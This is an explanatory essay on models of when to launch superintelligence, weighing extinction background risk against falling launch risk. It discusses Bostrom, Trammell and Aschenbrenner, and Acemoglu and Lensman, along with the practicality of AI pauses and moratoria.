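Waiting is not always safer for humanity, because other dangers continue. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the yearly background risk of extinction against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In that model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a successful launch is growing at the same proportional rate as background risk is reducing humanity's chance of survival. If the launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r, and b is the yearly background risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches b/(b + r). This is the same limit as in the last section, with human extinction replacing one person's death.

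The change has a large effect because humanity's background risk is so much lower than a person's. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the launch level is 0.9%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, people would wait 29 years instead of eight months. A background risk of 1% a year would raise the launch level to 8.7%, so a government that feared a nuclear war could reasonably want to launch much earlier than one that felt secure.

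Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that concern for humanity's survival should usually favour faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology, and progress passes through every level once. Suppose one stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year. The total risk from that stage is 9.5% if it lasts 50 years and 4.9% if it lasts 25. Stopping partway is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then continues forever. They add that richer societies will sacrifice more consumption for safety, so growth brings the safer period closer.

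This is a good argument against general stagnation, but a weaker one against pausing AI. Their result applies when everything that affects risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, protective measures arrive on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Pausing superintelligence while safety research continued would reverse that example. They also acknowledge that if each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk whenever it happens, hurrying leaves the total risk unchanged. Bostrom's launch is such an experiment, except that its risk falls while people wait.

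Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) studies damage short of extinction. In its model, society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back if it turns out badly, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, which is the opposite of what one would conclude from a go/no-go model. Gradual adoption limits harm that is confined to the industries using the technology, but it offers much less protection if a single system could kill everyone.

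### Would the waiting ever end?

Another objection is that a model counting only living people will recommend delay forever. Suppose it favours a three-year wait today. A year from now, the average person alive will still have 40 years left, so the model should again favour a three-year wait, and the launch will never happen.

The recommended wait depends on both how long people have left and the current risk, which falls while they wait. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years next year, when the risk is 45%. The risk level at which to launch stays at 18.6%, so the wait ends on schedule.

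The rule can still fail if people expect progress that never comes. If the risk stays at 50% while everyone still expects it to fall by 10% a year, they will calculate a best wait of 9.4 years every time. Revising the estimate of r would fix this, but it isn't obvious how many years without progress should count as proof that it has stopped. Many people would surely be reluctant to conclude that it has, because the launch level would then jump to 97.1% and the model would favour launching at a 50% risk.

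The launch level can also change for good reasons. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate from 2.5% to 1.25%, the launch level would fall from 18.6% to 10%, and people would rightly wait longer. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to 0.07%, the launch level would be zero.

That last case shows how delay could become permanent even without a medical breakthrough. Bostrom suggests that the people who control deployment might always come from groups that are neither very old nor very sick. By the time one group's preferred date arrived, a new group with its own reasons to wait would have taken over. The formula gives this result in the extreme case of a committee that always consists of healthy people in their early twenties. Their yearly hazard is already 0.07%, so their launch level is zero for as long as safety is improving at all, and they would never launch. An older committee would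 eventually launch because its launch level would be above zero.

Bostrom also mentions that people might put off a launch through ordinary procrastination each time the date came round. A swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may hesitate at the edge in the same way, and explaining that hesitation by impatience alone would require a discount rate of around 50% a minute. He thinks competition would probably prevent such delays, but worries that they could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

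### Is a pause possible?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between now and never "a false dichotomy". They say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it properly. If the risk is 99%, waiting is also the best choice under Bostrom's model, for 15.9 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35.5 years if it falls by 1%. Never building such minds is best only if research makes no progress in lowering the risk. So the two sides disagree mainly about how high the risk is and how fast research can lower it.

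They also suggest brain preservation for people who would die during a delay, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. If everyone used it and it had an even chance of working, the loss from waiting would be about half as large, and the 29.3% threshold for the ten-year wait would fall to 19.3%. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve enough of the brain, but notes that hardly anyone signs up. Unless that changes, preservation will make little difference to the average person's interests.

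Bostrom agrees that waiting can be better in principle, and his objections to a pause are mostly practical. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. Work might move to less careful countries, go underground or shift to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast once it ended. Enforcement might require an oppressive system of control, and a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

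A critic in the discussion of the paper replies that many items on this list describe a failed pause, so they don't count against one that works. The critic argues that a proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and that governments already control nuclear material and biological weapons without a global dictatorship. This fairly describes a successful pause, but people can only choose to attempt one, so they have to count the chance of failure.

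Using the earlier numbers, suppose that an attempted pause either achieves the ten-year wait or fails and raises the catastrophe risk of launching immediately by five percentage points. If the present risk is 50%, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 19%. If the present risk is 30%, that chance must be above about 87%, because even a successful wait is barely better than building now.

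A permanent ban is a more serious danger in this model because it leaves people with only 40 years. If the present risk is 50%, the pause is worthwhile unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 30.5%. If the present risk is 30%, a chance of just over 1% is enough to make the pause not worthwhile. Both limits would be higher if the model used real death rates, since the wait itself would then be worth more.

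Bostrom is most comfortable with the kind of pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the current lead, whoever holds it, at a few months. A six-month pause would lower a 50% risk only to 47.4% if the risk falls by 10% a year, but to 15.8% if it falls by 90% a year. A voluntary pause by one company is therefore useful mainly if the safety windfall is real.

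Longer waits would require government action. A national moratorium could last for years, but it might exempt military work. An international ban could cover military work too, but it would be more likely to become permanent, since no country would be left where development could continue. Bostrom also describes a more limited arrangement in which the United States and China, if neither were ahead, would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. A fixed period reduces the danger of a permanent ban, but it is suitable only when a short wait is enough. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the two governments would have to keep renewing the agreement for most of a decade.
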